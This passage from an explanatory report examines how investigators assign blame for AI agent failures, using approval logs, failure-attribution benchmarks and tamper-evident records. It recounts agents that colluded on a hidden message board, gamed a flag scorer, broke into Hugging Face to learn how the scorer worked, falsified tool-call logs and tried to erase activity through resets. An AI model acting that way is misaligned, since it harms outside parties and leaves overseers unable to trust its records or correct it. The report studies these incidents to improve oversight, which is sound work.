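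Experienced users also rely less on individual approvals. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% with experience. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Some of them may supervise by watching and stepping in, and a record of approvals would miss most of that oversight. The investigator would need to know whether the person was watching at the time and could have stopped the command before it ran.

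High approval rates also affect how much blame the rule's author gets. Suppose approvers accept dangerous commands as often as other commands, 93% of the time. Removing rule 7 would then have lowered the chance of losing the database only from 100% to 93%, so the author's blameworthiness, taken alone, is 0.07. It seems perverse to blame the author less for a careless rule because the approvers are careless too. The Shapley value avoids this by giving the author 0.535 and the approver 0.465, since the two together could have prevented the loss.

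### The Uber crash in Tempe

The fatal 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, discussed earlier, shows how much investigators can learn from records of both an automated system and the person supervising it. For its 2019 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had the car's data and video of the operator in the driver's seat.

The data showed that Uber's system detected Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road, 5.6 seconds before impact. The system repeatedly reclassified her but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency action to avoid braking for false alarms. An alert sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact. The video showed the operator looking down for much of the trip and looking up about a second before the crash. Streaming service records showed that a television program was playing on the operator's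 phone.

Kerkhove and colleagues use a simple model of a car under shared control, in which a collision occurs if there is an obstacle and neither the human driver nor the driving assistant brakes. In their example, the driver is distracted but the assistant brakes, and nobody is hurt. In Tempe, neither acted in time. If braking by either would have prevented the collision, both failures are but-for causes and each has a responsibility of 1, so any difference between them must be in blame.

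The NTSB had detailed enough records to identify failings by both the operator and Uber. It found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because her phone distracted her. It also listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Uber had reduced the number of operators per car from two to one a few months earlier. Its cameras could have shown managers whether operators were paying attention, but managers rarely checked the footage. The company could therefore have known about the risk of inattention well before the crash.

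Even with these records, the operator's lawyers were later able to argue that she had only been listening to the program and was looking at a work device. A camera that records the direction of a person's gaze may not show which of two screens the person was reading. Similarly, an approval log may not show whether Dana read the database's name.

### Does the nearest human absorb the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people tend to blame the human operator closest to an automated system's failure, even if that person had little control over it. She calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb blame and so protect the technological system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Her main cases are the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash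 of Air France Flight 447, where public accounts focused on operators who had received confusing information from complex systems.

The aftermath in Tempe seems to fit. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. An experiment supports the general claim. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues gave participants hypothetical crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car. When only one of them made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both did, participants blamed the machine less.

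One reply is that the nearest human may deserve the blame. The Tempe operator's job was to watch the road, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Elish's argument is consistent with such people being partly at fault, because it claims only that they receive more blame than they deserve. Chockler and Halpern's measures are compatible with both points, because their scores do not have to add up to 1, so a high degree of blame for the operator does not reduce Uber's.

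Investigators can also err by attributing every bad approval to poor design, which gives approvers less reason to read what they accept. A company can deflect attention onto its AI model as well as onto an employee, as Singh's criticism of the word "rogue" shows.

The choice of records affects which of these errors is more likely. Halpern (2014) points out in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* that a model with no variable for smoking cannot identify smoking as a cause of lung cancer. Similarly, a model of the Tempe crash with variables only for the car's software and the operator cannot assign responsibility to the decision to put one operator in each car.

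The log of the deleted database has the same defect. It gives Dana's name but identifies the rule only as number 7, with no author, date or reason, and it does not mention the registry's maintainer. Dana is therefore the only person a reader would know to ask about the loss, although with the rule-first gate she is the only one of the three whose decision had no effect on it.

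## Which recorded fields help people and AI systems find the failing step?

The arguments so far for recording each field rely on causal theory and a few investigations. Researchers have also tested some fields directly by removing them from traces and counting how often an AI system still finds the failing step. In this task, called failure attribution, the system receives the trace of a failed run and must name the component and step responsible.

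The task took its current form in 2025 with the Who&When dataset, which contains logs from 127 systems in which several AI agents cooperate. Human annotators labeled each failure with a responsible agent and a decisive step. The best accuracy at the time was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step.

The scores are low partly because the logs contain what each agent wrote but not the prompt it received. Chen and colleagues examined the dataset's 184 failures and concluded that in at least 21% of them, developers could not reliably find the failing step from the outputs alone. In one such case, the researchers reran the original system to recover the missing inputs, which largely resolved the ambiguity.

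### Taking fields out of a trace

Chen and colleagues built TraceElephant, the set of 220 failed runs mentioned earlier, to measure how much the missing fields help in finding the failing step. The failures come from 380 runs of three systems. Captain-Agent assembles a new team of agents for each task, Magentic-One has a fixed team under one coordinating agent, and SWE-Agent is a single agent that edits code. The tasks are research questions and software bugs from public benchmarks. Each trace has three groups of fields.

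| Group | Contents |
|---|---|
| Metadata | The task, the agents with their prompts and tools, and the system's design documents and code |
| Inputs | Everything a component received at each step, including instructions, earlier messages and context the system added |
| Outputs | The component's response and, for a tool call, the tool's name, arguments, reply and status |

Three people with at least a year's experience debugging such systems labeled the failures. Before any discussion, their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.72 for the responsible component and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They then discussed the uncertain cases until they were unanimous. Even experts with complete traces sometimes chose different steps at first, and the final labels do not show which cases they disagreed on.

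The researchers next gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, the traces with some fields removed. One method puts the whole trace into a single prompt. The other, which they call agentic, lets the model look through the outputs and open the full input of any step it selects.

| Fields available | Component, single prompt | Step, single prompt | Component, agentic | Step, agentic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.30 |
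| No metadata | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| No inputs | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Outputs only | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.17 |

Inputs were more useful than metadata. With the agentic method, removing inputs lowered step accuracy by 11 points, while removing metadata lowered it by 7. Removing both lowered it by 13 points, less than the sum, so the two groups probably contain some of the same information. The removals reduced accuracy more for finding the step than for finding the component. A reader of the outputs can often guess which agent did badly, but needs the inputs to tell whether that agent misused good information or never received it.

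In the deleted-database run, a trace that recorded only outputs would include the registry's reply, because replies to tool calls count as outputs, but it would not show whether the whole reply reached the model. If the harness had cut off a warning about live connections, the trace would make it look as though the model had ignored the warning.

The experiment never removed the tool records, so it does not measure their value. The fields also do not include permission rules or approvals. Knowing the correct outcome helped too: step accuracy fell from 30.3% to 26.1% when the model had no reference answer or test result.

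Re-execution improved accuracy less than the inputs did. The model proposed up to three candidate steps, and the researchers re-ran the system with a changed input at each one. Step accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about six more runs out of 220, and component accuracy rose from 65.9% to 66.7%. But the researchers checked only whether the agent's behavior improved in the three steps after each change, which is weaker evidence than running the task to the end to see whether it succeeded.

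*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) tested another field, the chain of thought. It used 311 runs of an agent playing a text game, and the benchmark's builders had deliberately caused one error in each run. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found the error in 56% to 59% of runs when given the reasoning text and in 11% to 15% without it. The effect may be smaller in other settings, because many of these errors were visible mainly in the reasoning. In one run, for example, the agent declared a book ready to be placed before it had found one.

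### What counts as the failing step?

Who&When and TraceElephant define the failing step differently. Who&When uses the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed:

i* = min { i : the run succeeds if step i is corrected and the later steps follow from the correction }

TraceElephant uses the earliest step after which failure was inevitable:

t* = min { t : every feasible continuation after step t fails }

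For the deleted database, the correction definition points to the wrong label if the registry's reply counts as a step and M = L.

Under the inevitability definition, the gate is the failing step. After the registry replied, the model could still have checked for live connections, and after the model issued its command, the gate could still have blocked it. Chen and colleagues give a similar example, in which an agent invents a fact and a verifier two steps later fails to notice. They attribute that failure to the verifier because it was meant to catch such errors.

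The table compares both answers with the Halpern-Pearl verdict for the gate that applies a matching rule immediately.

| Event | Correction definition | Inevitability definition | Halpern-Pearl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry returns the wrong label | failing step | | cause |
| Model issues the delete command | | | cause |
| Gate releases the command under rule 7 | | failing step | cause |
| Dana accepts | | | not a cause |

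Each benchmark definition selects one of several actual causes. The correction definition uses a but-for test, selecting the earliest step whose correction would have prevented the failure. It therefore misses overdetermined causes, such as two agents' independent decisions to delete "orders", because correcting either decision alone would not have prevented the deletion.

The inevitability definition depends on which continuations are "feasible". Under rule 7, this gate was certain to release the command, so one could argue that the loss became inevitable when the model issued it. To blame the gate, we have to treat a refusal as feasible on the grounds that a gate ought to stop such commands. That is a judgment about norms, like the normality rankings that Halpern and Hitchcock add to causal models.

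Many failures have no step that makes the task impossible to complete. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied customer-service agents for a simulated airline and a simulated shop. They replayed every failed run and looked for the first change to the company's records that made the correct result impossible. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) had such a change. In the others, the agent had stopped or handed the customer to a person while the task could still have been finished. The share of failures with such a change ranged from 2.3% in the simulated shop to 87.4% for a different agent on telecom tasks.

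When a failure has no point of no return, the labels mark the step where the agent gave up, which is usually the end of the run. On the sets of runs where most failures were like this, a rule that always picks the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. On failures with a point of no return confirmed by replay, the same rule did little better than chance. Deleting a database is closer to this second kind of failure, since an agent that has deleted the only copy cannot undo it.

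Some apparent errors by AI diagnosers are disagreements about the definition of the failing step. On one set of airline runs, the model Mistral-Small-24B agreed with 41% of the labels. After Naagarajan and Streif told it to name the point where the agent gave up, it agreed with 85%.

A single label also leaves out other errors in the same run. In TRAIL, another collection of traces, 81% of 143 traces contain more than one annotated error, with about four on average. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* proposes a benchmark that accepts several plausible answers, and concludes that earlier findings that language models performed poorly were largely due to the limits of the benchmarks.

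### How accurate are automated methods?

Prompting a model with a whole trace is still a weak way to find the failing step. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, got 17.9% step accuracy on Who&When this way with GLM-5.2, and 52.7% using the same model in a more elaborate procedure. Their program first builds a graph of which steps depend on which. Some links come from the form of the exchange, such as a tool request and its result, and others from the content, such as a calculation that uses a number found earlier. The program then lists suspicious steps, traces where each error came from and what it affected, and prompts the model to choose the decisive step.

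In one run, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, another agent misread it at step 16, and step 19 gave the wrong count. The links from step 12 to 16 to 19 let the program compare the table with the second agent's reading of it and identify step 16 as the failing step. When the researchers removed only the links between errors and their effects, and gave the model the same steps and evidence, accuracy fell from 52.7% to 40.2%.

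A record of how the steps depend on one another is therefore useful alongside their text. In this system, a language model inferred most of these links from the text and may have made mistakes. Developers could record some links directly, for example by giving each request and its reply the same identifier, but the experiment did not test recorded links.

In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) also use a graph, and add a search for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. They then use a model to assess whether repairing each candidate step would have made the run succeed, without re-running it. They report step accuracy 3.45 and 4.40 percentage points above the previous best on the two parts of Who&When.

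*AgenTracer*, an earlier method, created labeled failures for training by actually re-executing runs with corrections and by injecting faults. It then trained an 8-billion-parameter model that outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on Who&When by up to 18.18%.

The following table gives the best step accuracy from the dependency-graph study, from TraceElephant and from a study of models' internal activity, described below.

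| Runs | Step accuracy | Model and method |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, all 184 | 52.7% | GLM-5.2 with a dependency graph |
| Who&When, shorter runs | 52.4% | GPT-5.6 Terra with a prompt only |
| Who&When, longer runs | 39.3% | Claude Opus 4.8 with a prompt only |
| Injected errors, 300 text runs | 80.3% | GLM-5.2 with a dependency graph |
| Injected errors, 100 image and video runs | 80.0% | Qwen3.8-Max with a dependency graph |
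| TraceElephant, 220 | 33.3% | GPT-4o with re-execution |

Finding the failing step is much harder in long runs. On the longest Who&When runs, which had 33 to 130 steps, GLM-5.2 with the dependency graph found the exact step only 17.2% of the time. By comparison, the research model in Anthropic's incident took more than 1,200 actions.

The runs with injected errors come from *Who&When Pro*, a collection of 12,326 failures. Its builders replayed the beginning of a successful run exactly, injected an error, and, according to *ReCast* (2026), kept only the runs that then failed. The labels therefore have stronger causal evidence behind them than an annotator's opinion, but the injection can leave clues that a natural failure would not.

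Xu and Gao found such a clue in the text-game runs. In 310 of 311 runs, the injected error was the last step with recorded reasoning, so a rule that picks that step is right 99.7% of the time. Models fine-tuned on these labels scored at least 99.7%, but lost between 31 and 99 points when the researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps. Models that were only prompted lost at most 9 points. The results in the table come from prompted models, so they are less likely to depend on the missing reasoning.

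The method that finds more injected errors can find fewer natural ones. On another benchmark, Xu and Gao compared GPT-4.1 with a simple classifier that sees only the words of the current step. The classifier found 65.7% of injected errors and 20.0% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%. Investigators of real incidents should therefore give more weight to results on natural failures.

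### Do models know more than they report?

In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined whether models fail to name the failing step because they cannot recognize it or because their answers don't reflect what they recognize. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict whether each step was the failing one. On the shorter Who&When runs, the best of three prompting methods reached 14.3% accuracy with the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, while a probe on the same model reached 47.6%.

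The researchers then tried to make the model use this information. Some parts of the network, called attention heads, tend to focus on the failing step, and others strongly influence the answer. The researchers took the step that most of the first group focused on and strengthened its signal in the second. This raised the model's accuracy to 30.2% without showing it the correct label.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that models encode more about the failing step than their answers show. But the probes were trained on labeled examples from the same dataset and the prompted models were not, so part of the difference may come from learning what the annotators tended to choose. In Xu and Gao's tests, a probe on a different Qwen model found 77.8% of injected errors but only 30.9% of natural ones, so a probe can do well on one kind of failure without learning to diagnose others. The failures in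 Who&When are natural, however, so clues left by injecting errors cannot explain the result there.

Prompted larger models did as well as the small models with a probe. GPT-5.6 Terra reached 52.4% on the shorter runs, and Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82.1% of the longer ones. The percentages imply test sets of 63 shorter and 28 longer runs, so one longer run changes a score by 3.6 percentage points.

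### Testing a diagnosis by acting on it

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tests diagnoses by replaying failed runs, without using labels. Its agents handle refunds, orders and stock for a simulated online shop. A second model reads a failed run, picks one step and proposes a different action. *ReplayRCA* restores the shop to its exact state before that step, carries out the new action, and lets the original agent continue, five times. It also replays the original action five times from the same point and subtracts that success rate from the new action's, so that the diagnosis isn't credited with recoveries that would have happened anyway. Replaying the original action at randomly chosen steps led to success 27.7% of the time.

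Of 13 models tested on 62 failures, Grok 4.7 raised the success rate the most, by 51.3 percentage points (95% interval 40 to 63). GPT-6 Astra raised it by 42.9 points. No difference between any two models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model, perhaps because some runs contained several independent mistakes.

In one 44-step run about compensation for late deliveries, several steps were candidates for the cause. Tian and Pearl's formula converts the replay results into the probability that the original action was necessary for the failure.

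| Proposed change | Successes with the change | Successes with the original action | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order at step 34 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.6 |
| Change the refund at step 42 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 |
| Rewrite the email at step 43 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 |

Five replays per action give only rough estimates, but the original actions at steps 34 and 43 may both have been but-for causes. Under the correction definition, the label would be step 34 if looking up the order would have saved this particular run, and otherwise perhaps step 43. The answer depends on the noise in the original run. Scoring against a label that allows only one of these steps would count a working repair at the other as an error.

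Canale and Soulis say that their score measures whether correcting the chosen step works, not whether that step is the root cause. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, correcting either step can work. The standard also affects which model looks best. If they had scored each model by how often it chose the step that most other models chose, GPT-6 Astra would have ranked first and Grok 4.7 third.

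All these benchmarks start from a task that an agent failed to complete. An agent that reached its goal by breaking into an outsider's systems could count as a success, so there would be no failure to trace. If a benchmark checked only that the unused test databases were gone, the agent that also deleted "orders" would pass.

The benchmarks also have no cases where a diagnoser must decide whether a permission rule or an approver released a command, so they don't show how much a "released by" field would help. Researchers could measure this by running the same deletion through a rule-first gate and a person-first gate, then removing the field from half of the traces. They would know the right answer from the gate's design, so they could count how often people and AI systems blamed Dana for a command that rule 7 had already released.

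## What can be concluded when the record is incomplete or false?

Benchmarks for failure attribution sometimes omit fields, but the entries they contain are generally true. People who investigated the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face could not assume that about their records. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a flag. Agents that were supposed to work alone began leaving each other messages in a shared software service. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count roughly 1,200 agents on this message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations.

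They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the full chain of thought. They also had a copy of the message board, and pieced its 1.2 million entries together into more than 70,000 messages and files. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers as well.

For the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Transcripts selected this way help to reconstruct an attack but are poor evidence of why it happened, because they tend to leave out agents that read the same messages and did not attack. The set also contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts found with a simple search for any contact with the board. The investigators learned only then that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in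 one of the agents' projects, usually meant an agent that had organized much of the work. A causal model built from the first set would have had no variable for that agent.

### Estimating what is missing

Investigators can check two records of the same events against each other. Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random from the board and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. It found the exact action for 93. It could trace six more only to an agent in the set or to a script that such an agent had written. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, and a bit over 90% of the activity itself. With a sample of 100, the 95% confidence interval for the second figure runs from about 86% to 97%.

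Much of the loss came from resets of the agents' containers, the isolated workspaces where their commands ran. A reset returned both the workspace and the agent's memory to an earlier state. Two of the sampled messages came from an agent that had lost work this way. When it later found them, it wrote in its reasoning that it did not remember sending them.

The estimate covers only agents that wrote on this board. It also compares two records that both came from OpenAI, so it could not detect an agent whose messages and transcript were both absent. Nothing suggests that OpenAI removed any agent's records, but only records held by someone else could rule that out.

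Gaps matter most for claims that something never happened. The investigators searched for agents that tried to warn a human and found three to six that briefly considered it and none that did. If the transcripts hold 93% of the activity, the chance that a single warning is missing from them is 7%, and the chance that three independent warnings are all missing is about 0.03%. But these figures assume that the gaps are unrelated to what the agents were doing. Some agents tried to cause resets to erase recent activity. The investigators saw no sign that any of them succeeded, but an investigator should not treat gaps as random when an agent has a reason to create them.

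### The questions that stayed open

| Gap | Causal question it leaves open |
|---|---|
| No times for individual actions | Did an agent act because of a message, or before the message existed? |
| Activity lost in resets or cut off early | Did an unrecorded step lead to a recorded one? |
| Messages sent through other services | Did an agent have an idea itself or get it from another agent? |
| Main model unavailable | Would the agents have attacked under other conditions? |
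| Training out of scope | Why were the agents ready to cooperate and to exceed their task? |
| Safeguards out of scope | Would a filter or monitor have stopped the attack? |

The investigators partly filled the first gap. The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times, but agents sometimes looked up the time during a run. Wijk and colleagues estimated the times in between by assuming that the steps were evenly spaced. When they hid a known time and estimated it from its neighbors, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, though one was about nine hours off. The test overrepresented stretches with many known times. The estimates are accurate enough to order the agents' discovery of Hugging Face credentials on July 10 and the break-in on July 11. But one estimate in ten was off by a minute or more, so the method would often fail to order events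 in the case of the deleted database, where a rule-first gate deletes the data half a minute before Dana answers.

The loss of the main model is more serious. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI deactivated and encrypted after the incident, and the company told the investigators that its own researchers could not use it either. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce correct flags without solving their tasks. But the published paper on ExploitGym led them to believe that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained in the wrong way, a check that OpenAI's scorer did not make. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

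What the agents wrote to themselves and to each other suggests that they would have left Hugging Face alone if they had known this, but it doesn't establish it. Anthropic based its withdrawn explanation of Mythos 5 on the same kind of evidence. Nobody has published a re-run of OpenAI's model with altered evidence. One may still be possible, because OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the model's weights as quarantined, not destroyed.

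The same summary reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198 of the 898 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved. Since these made up only 22% of the tasks, this is good evidence that apparently impossible tasks drive agents toward such behavior in general. A re-run would be needed to test whether a particular agent would have stayed out of the attack if given a solvable task, and what influence the instructions had. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report does not include the exact prompt.

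Training may have contributed too. According to OpenAI's technical report, the main model trained during a period when agents already had an earlier message board and unintended internet access. The July agents may therefore have learned to look for such a channel. The company's summary states that rebuilding the service in early July cleared the earlier messages, but according to the technical report, OpenAI preserved the old installation's storage. If that copy includes the messages, someone could still compare the two boards. The outside investigators saw only one transcript from before the rebuild.

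The technical report concludes that the guardrails OpenAI uses in its products would have detected the incident. This is a counterfactual claim by the company that built the guardrails, and the outside investigation had no mandate to test it. Wijk and colleagues think the cybersecurity filters, which OpenAI had switched off for the test, would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but they did not examine the question.

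### When the agent can write its own record

The investigators found falsified tool-call entries in about 7% of the transcripts, all of them small tests as far as they could tell. They could not rule out subtler cases, because a successful falsification might leave no trace. However, they expected that agents capable of it would also have left some half-successful attempts, and they saw none.

Every definition of actual cause starts from the values the variables actually took. If an agent could have written or changed the entry that supplies a value, the entry is only a claim, and an investigator needs an independent source before relying on it. For example, the log of the deleted database contains the line "orders: label = test". If the registry's own server wrote that line, L = 1 is an observation. But if the agent had write access to the log, the registry may have returned the right label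 and the model may have ignored it. In that case, the false entry would lead the investigator to identify the registry as the cause instead of the model.

The same doubt applies to the message board. OpenAI copied it on July 20, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the machines it ran on. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages, since earlier attempts to edit or delete them had apparently failed and the agents had little reason to try again. But the investigators had no transcripts from July 19 to check this.

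Testimony can still be good evidence. Most of the sampled messages matched an action in a transcript, and to invent a conversation, an agent would have had to falsify both the messages and the transcript.

### What each safeguard proves

The most direct remedy is to record the agent's actions somewhere the agent cannot reach. A gate or a small relay between the agent and its tools can write each entry to a machine for which the agent has no credentials. The entry then proves that a certain request or reply passed that point, but not what the tool did with the request. The recorder also needs protection, since OpenAI's agents later took over parts of the infrastructure around them. METR argued in October 2026 that companies should treat the tools they use to observe agents as security-critical infrastructure.

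Append-only storage allows new entries but prevents anyone with ordinary access from changing or deleting old ones. An administrator may be able to switch this protection off, and the storage does not check whether new entries are true.

A hash chain makes later changes to the record detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and with a good function nobody can feasibly find a second text that gives the same code. In a chain, the program calculates each entry's hash from the entry's text and the previous hash, so each hash depends on that entry and every earlier one.

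For example, a toy hash function could add up the alphabet positions of an entry's letters (a = 1, z = 26), add 31 times the previous entry's hash, and keep the last three digits. The first entry has no previous hash, so its hash is the sum of its letter positions, 96.

| Entry | Original hash | Hash if someone changes "test" to "live" |
|---|---|---|
| label test | 096 | 080 |
| delete orders | 106 | 610 |
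| rule releases | 426 | 050 |

Changing one word in the first entry changes all three hashes. Real systems need a function such as SHA-256, because with this one, anyone could rearrange the letters in an entry without changing its hash.

The last hash is useful only if a copy exists somewhere else. Otherwise, whoever changed the first entry could recalculate the other hashes too, and the log would look consistent. Suppose the company sends 426 to an outside service right after the deletion. Anyone can later recalculate the chain and see that a log ending in 050 is not the one that existed then. The outside copy also exposes a log that someone has cut short, as long as the missing entries are older than the copy.

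A hash chain therefore shows that nobody has changed an entry since the company deposited the hash, but not that the entry was true when the program wrote it. If the registry returned "live" but a false "test" entered the log, the false entry would still pass the chain's check. A hash chain would not have exposed the falsified entries in OpenAI's transcripts, which were already false when the system recorded them.

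Digital signatures also can't show that a message is true. Nineteen of the agents had published keys on the board by the end of July 13 so that others could check who had sent a message. A valid signature proves only that someone with the key signed the text.

To check whether an entry is true, an investigator has to compare it with a record that someone else kept. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack this way. On July 20, its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to its own security incident. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's software service and the same outside account. Because neither company had arranged its records to fit the other's, these matches are strong evidence that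 the agents were the intruders, but they do not show why the agents did it.

Third parties' records also survive when a company doesn't disclose an incident. The Next Web reports that outside researchers found more than 15,000 edits on a German-language wiki for programmers and traced them to OpenAI agents that had used the wiki as a message board in May. According to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it.

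However, two accounts that agree are not always independent. OpenAI's report drew partly on the METR and Redwood investigation, which relied on data from OpenAI. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence of what the agents did than the match with Hugging Face's records.

### From one cause to a set of possible causes

Suppose the gate in the deleted-database incident logged that rule 7 released the command. The table shows how the verdict becomes less specific as such evidence is lost, if the only other document is the one stating that either permission was enough.

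| Surviving evidence | Verdict on the rule and the acceptance |
|---|---|
| Both decisions, and an entry that rule 7 released the command | The rule was a cause and the acceptance was not |
| Both decisions, but not which one took effect | The rule, the acceptance, or the two jointly |
| Only the command and the deletion it carried out | Any of these, or neither if the command bypassed the gate |

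The model's delete command is a cause in every row, so a report should state that separately from the open question. For the second row, the finding could read:

> The model's delete command was a cause of the loss. Rule 7, Dana's acceptance, or both together released the command, but the gate did not record which. The database server's login records may show which, and we have asked for them.

In such a finding, the investigator lists every possibility that fits the evidence and identifies the record that would show which one is correct. This also keeps readers from assuming that the only name in the log is the culprit's. "Cause undetermined" would be too weak because it would leave out what the investigator knows about the command.

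The same applies to numbers. Dana's degree of responsibility depends on the gate, so the report should give it as "between 0 and 1". Reporting the midpoint would mean assuming, without evidence, that neither permission had priority.

Records of other runs can narrow down the possible causes. If the gate released the command based on the rule every other time both permissions were present that month, it probably did so here, unless someone changed the software in between. The report should present this as an inference from other runs, not as something observed in this one.

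It helps to state where each value came from, as Wijk and colleagues do throughout. For example, they attribute to OpenAI the assurance that the transcripts were unredacted, and add that they noticed no redaction themselves. In the database case, the investigator could mark each of the five variables as recorded outside the agent's reach, supplied by the agent, supplied by the company, or inferred. If the delete command comes from the server's log and the label only from the agent's, a reader can see which part of the explanation would fail if the agent's log proved false.

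### AI systems as analysts

The METR and Redwood investigators could not read all 1,300 transcripts themselves, because many ran to millions of tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, and 65,000 hours to read 1,300 transcripts of that length. The investigators delegated most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which searched every transcript for 12 kinds of behavior and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. OpenAI supplied the computing credits, worth roughly $400,000.

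The analysts made mistakes that their supervisors did not catch for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under a harmless description. The first analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the change.

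This resembles the failure of Anthropic's monitor, which flagged far fewer of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's justifications. The problem was worse here because the analyst, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also one of the two models in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. Wijk and colleagues found no specific evidence that it lied to them, but they are not confident that they would have noticed.

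The completeness estimate also depended on these analysts. If the search failed to trace a message to an action, the action may have been missing from the transcripts or the analyst may have overlooked it. A wrong match would make the transcripts look more complete than they were.

Wijk and colleagues think a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but they consider an investigation of this size infeasible in six days without AI. Investigators in this position can limit the effect of such errors by using a model from another developer for part of the work. They could also plant known incidents in the transcripts to measure how many the AI analysts miss. People should also read passages chosen at random, as these investigators did to some extent, because an analyst that overlooks something will not select it for review.

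### The terms of access

OpenAI set the dates the investigation could cover, June 26 to July 13, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The questions excluded how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well the safeguards worked. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations from the models' reasoning to thirty.

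One objection is that investigators who depend on a company for data, computing credits and future invitations cannot be fully independent of it. Another is that companies in other industries already accept closer inspection. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, compares AI companies with the makers of nuclear and aircraft systems. Those makers also have intellectual property to protect, yet outsiders get access to their systems.

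Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions. In their defense, they took no payment apart from the credits, and they state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to those conclusions except where the report notes it. OpenAI also invited them back twice after they had described the gaps in their data, and gave them the broader set of transcripts that made the completeness estimate possible.

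That defense is stronger for the account of what the agents did than for the findings about causes. The account is based on two large records that mostly match each other, and partly on Hugging Face's evidence. The terms limited the search for causes more, because they excluded two important candidates, training and safeguards. According to The Decoder, METR has called for outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyze their training data, which is more access than it received.

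## What do the law and accident investigation require to be kept?

Regulators decided what an airline's aircraft must record years before any crash, and after a crash a government agency takes possession of the recorders. The airline cannot negotiate the terms of the investigation the way OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack. The rules for AI agents are much newer, and most require a log or a report without specifying enough of its contents to establish the cause of a failure.

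### How flight recorders came to record more

US regulators first required airliners to carry flight data recorders in the late 1950s. Early recorders scratched five measurements onto metal foil: time, altitude, airspeed, heading and vertical acceleration. Investigators could use these to plot a crashing aircraft's path, but often could not explain why it took that path.

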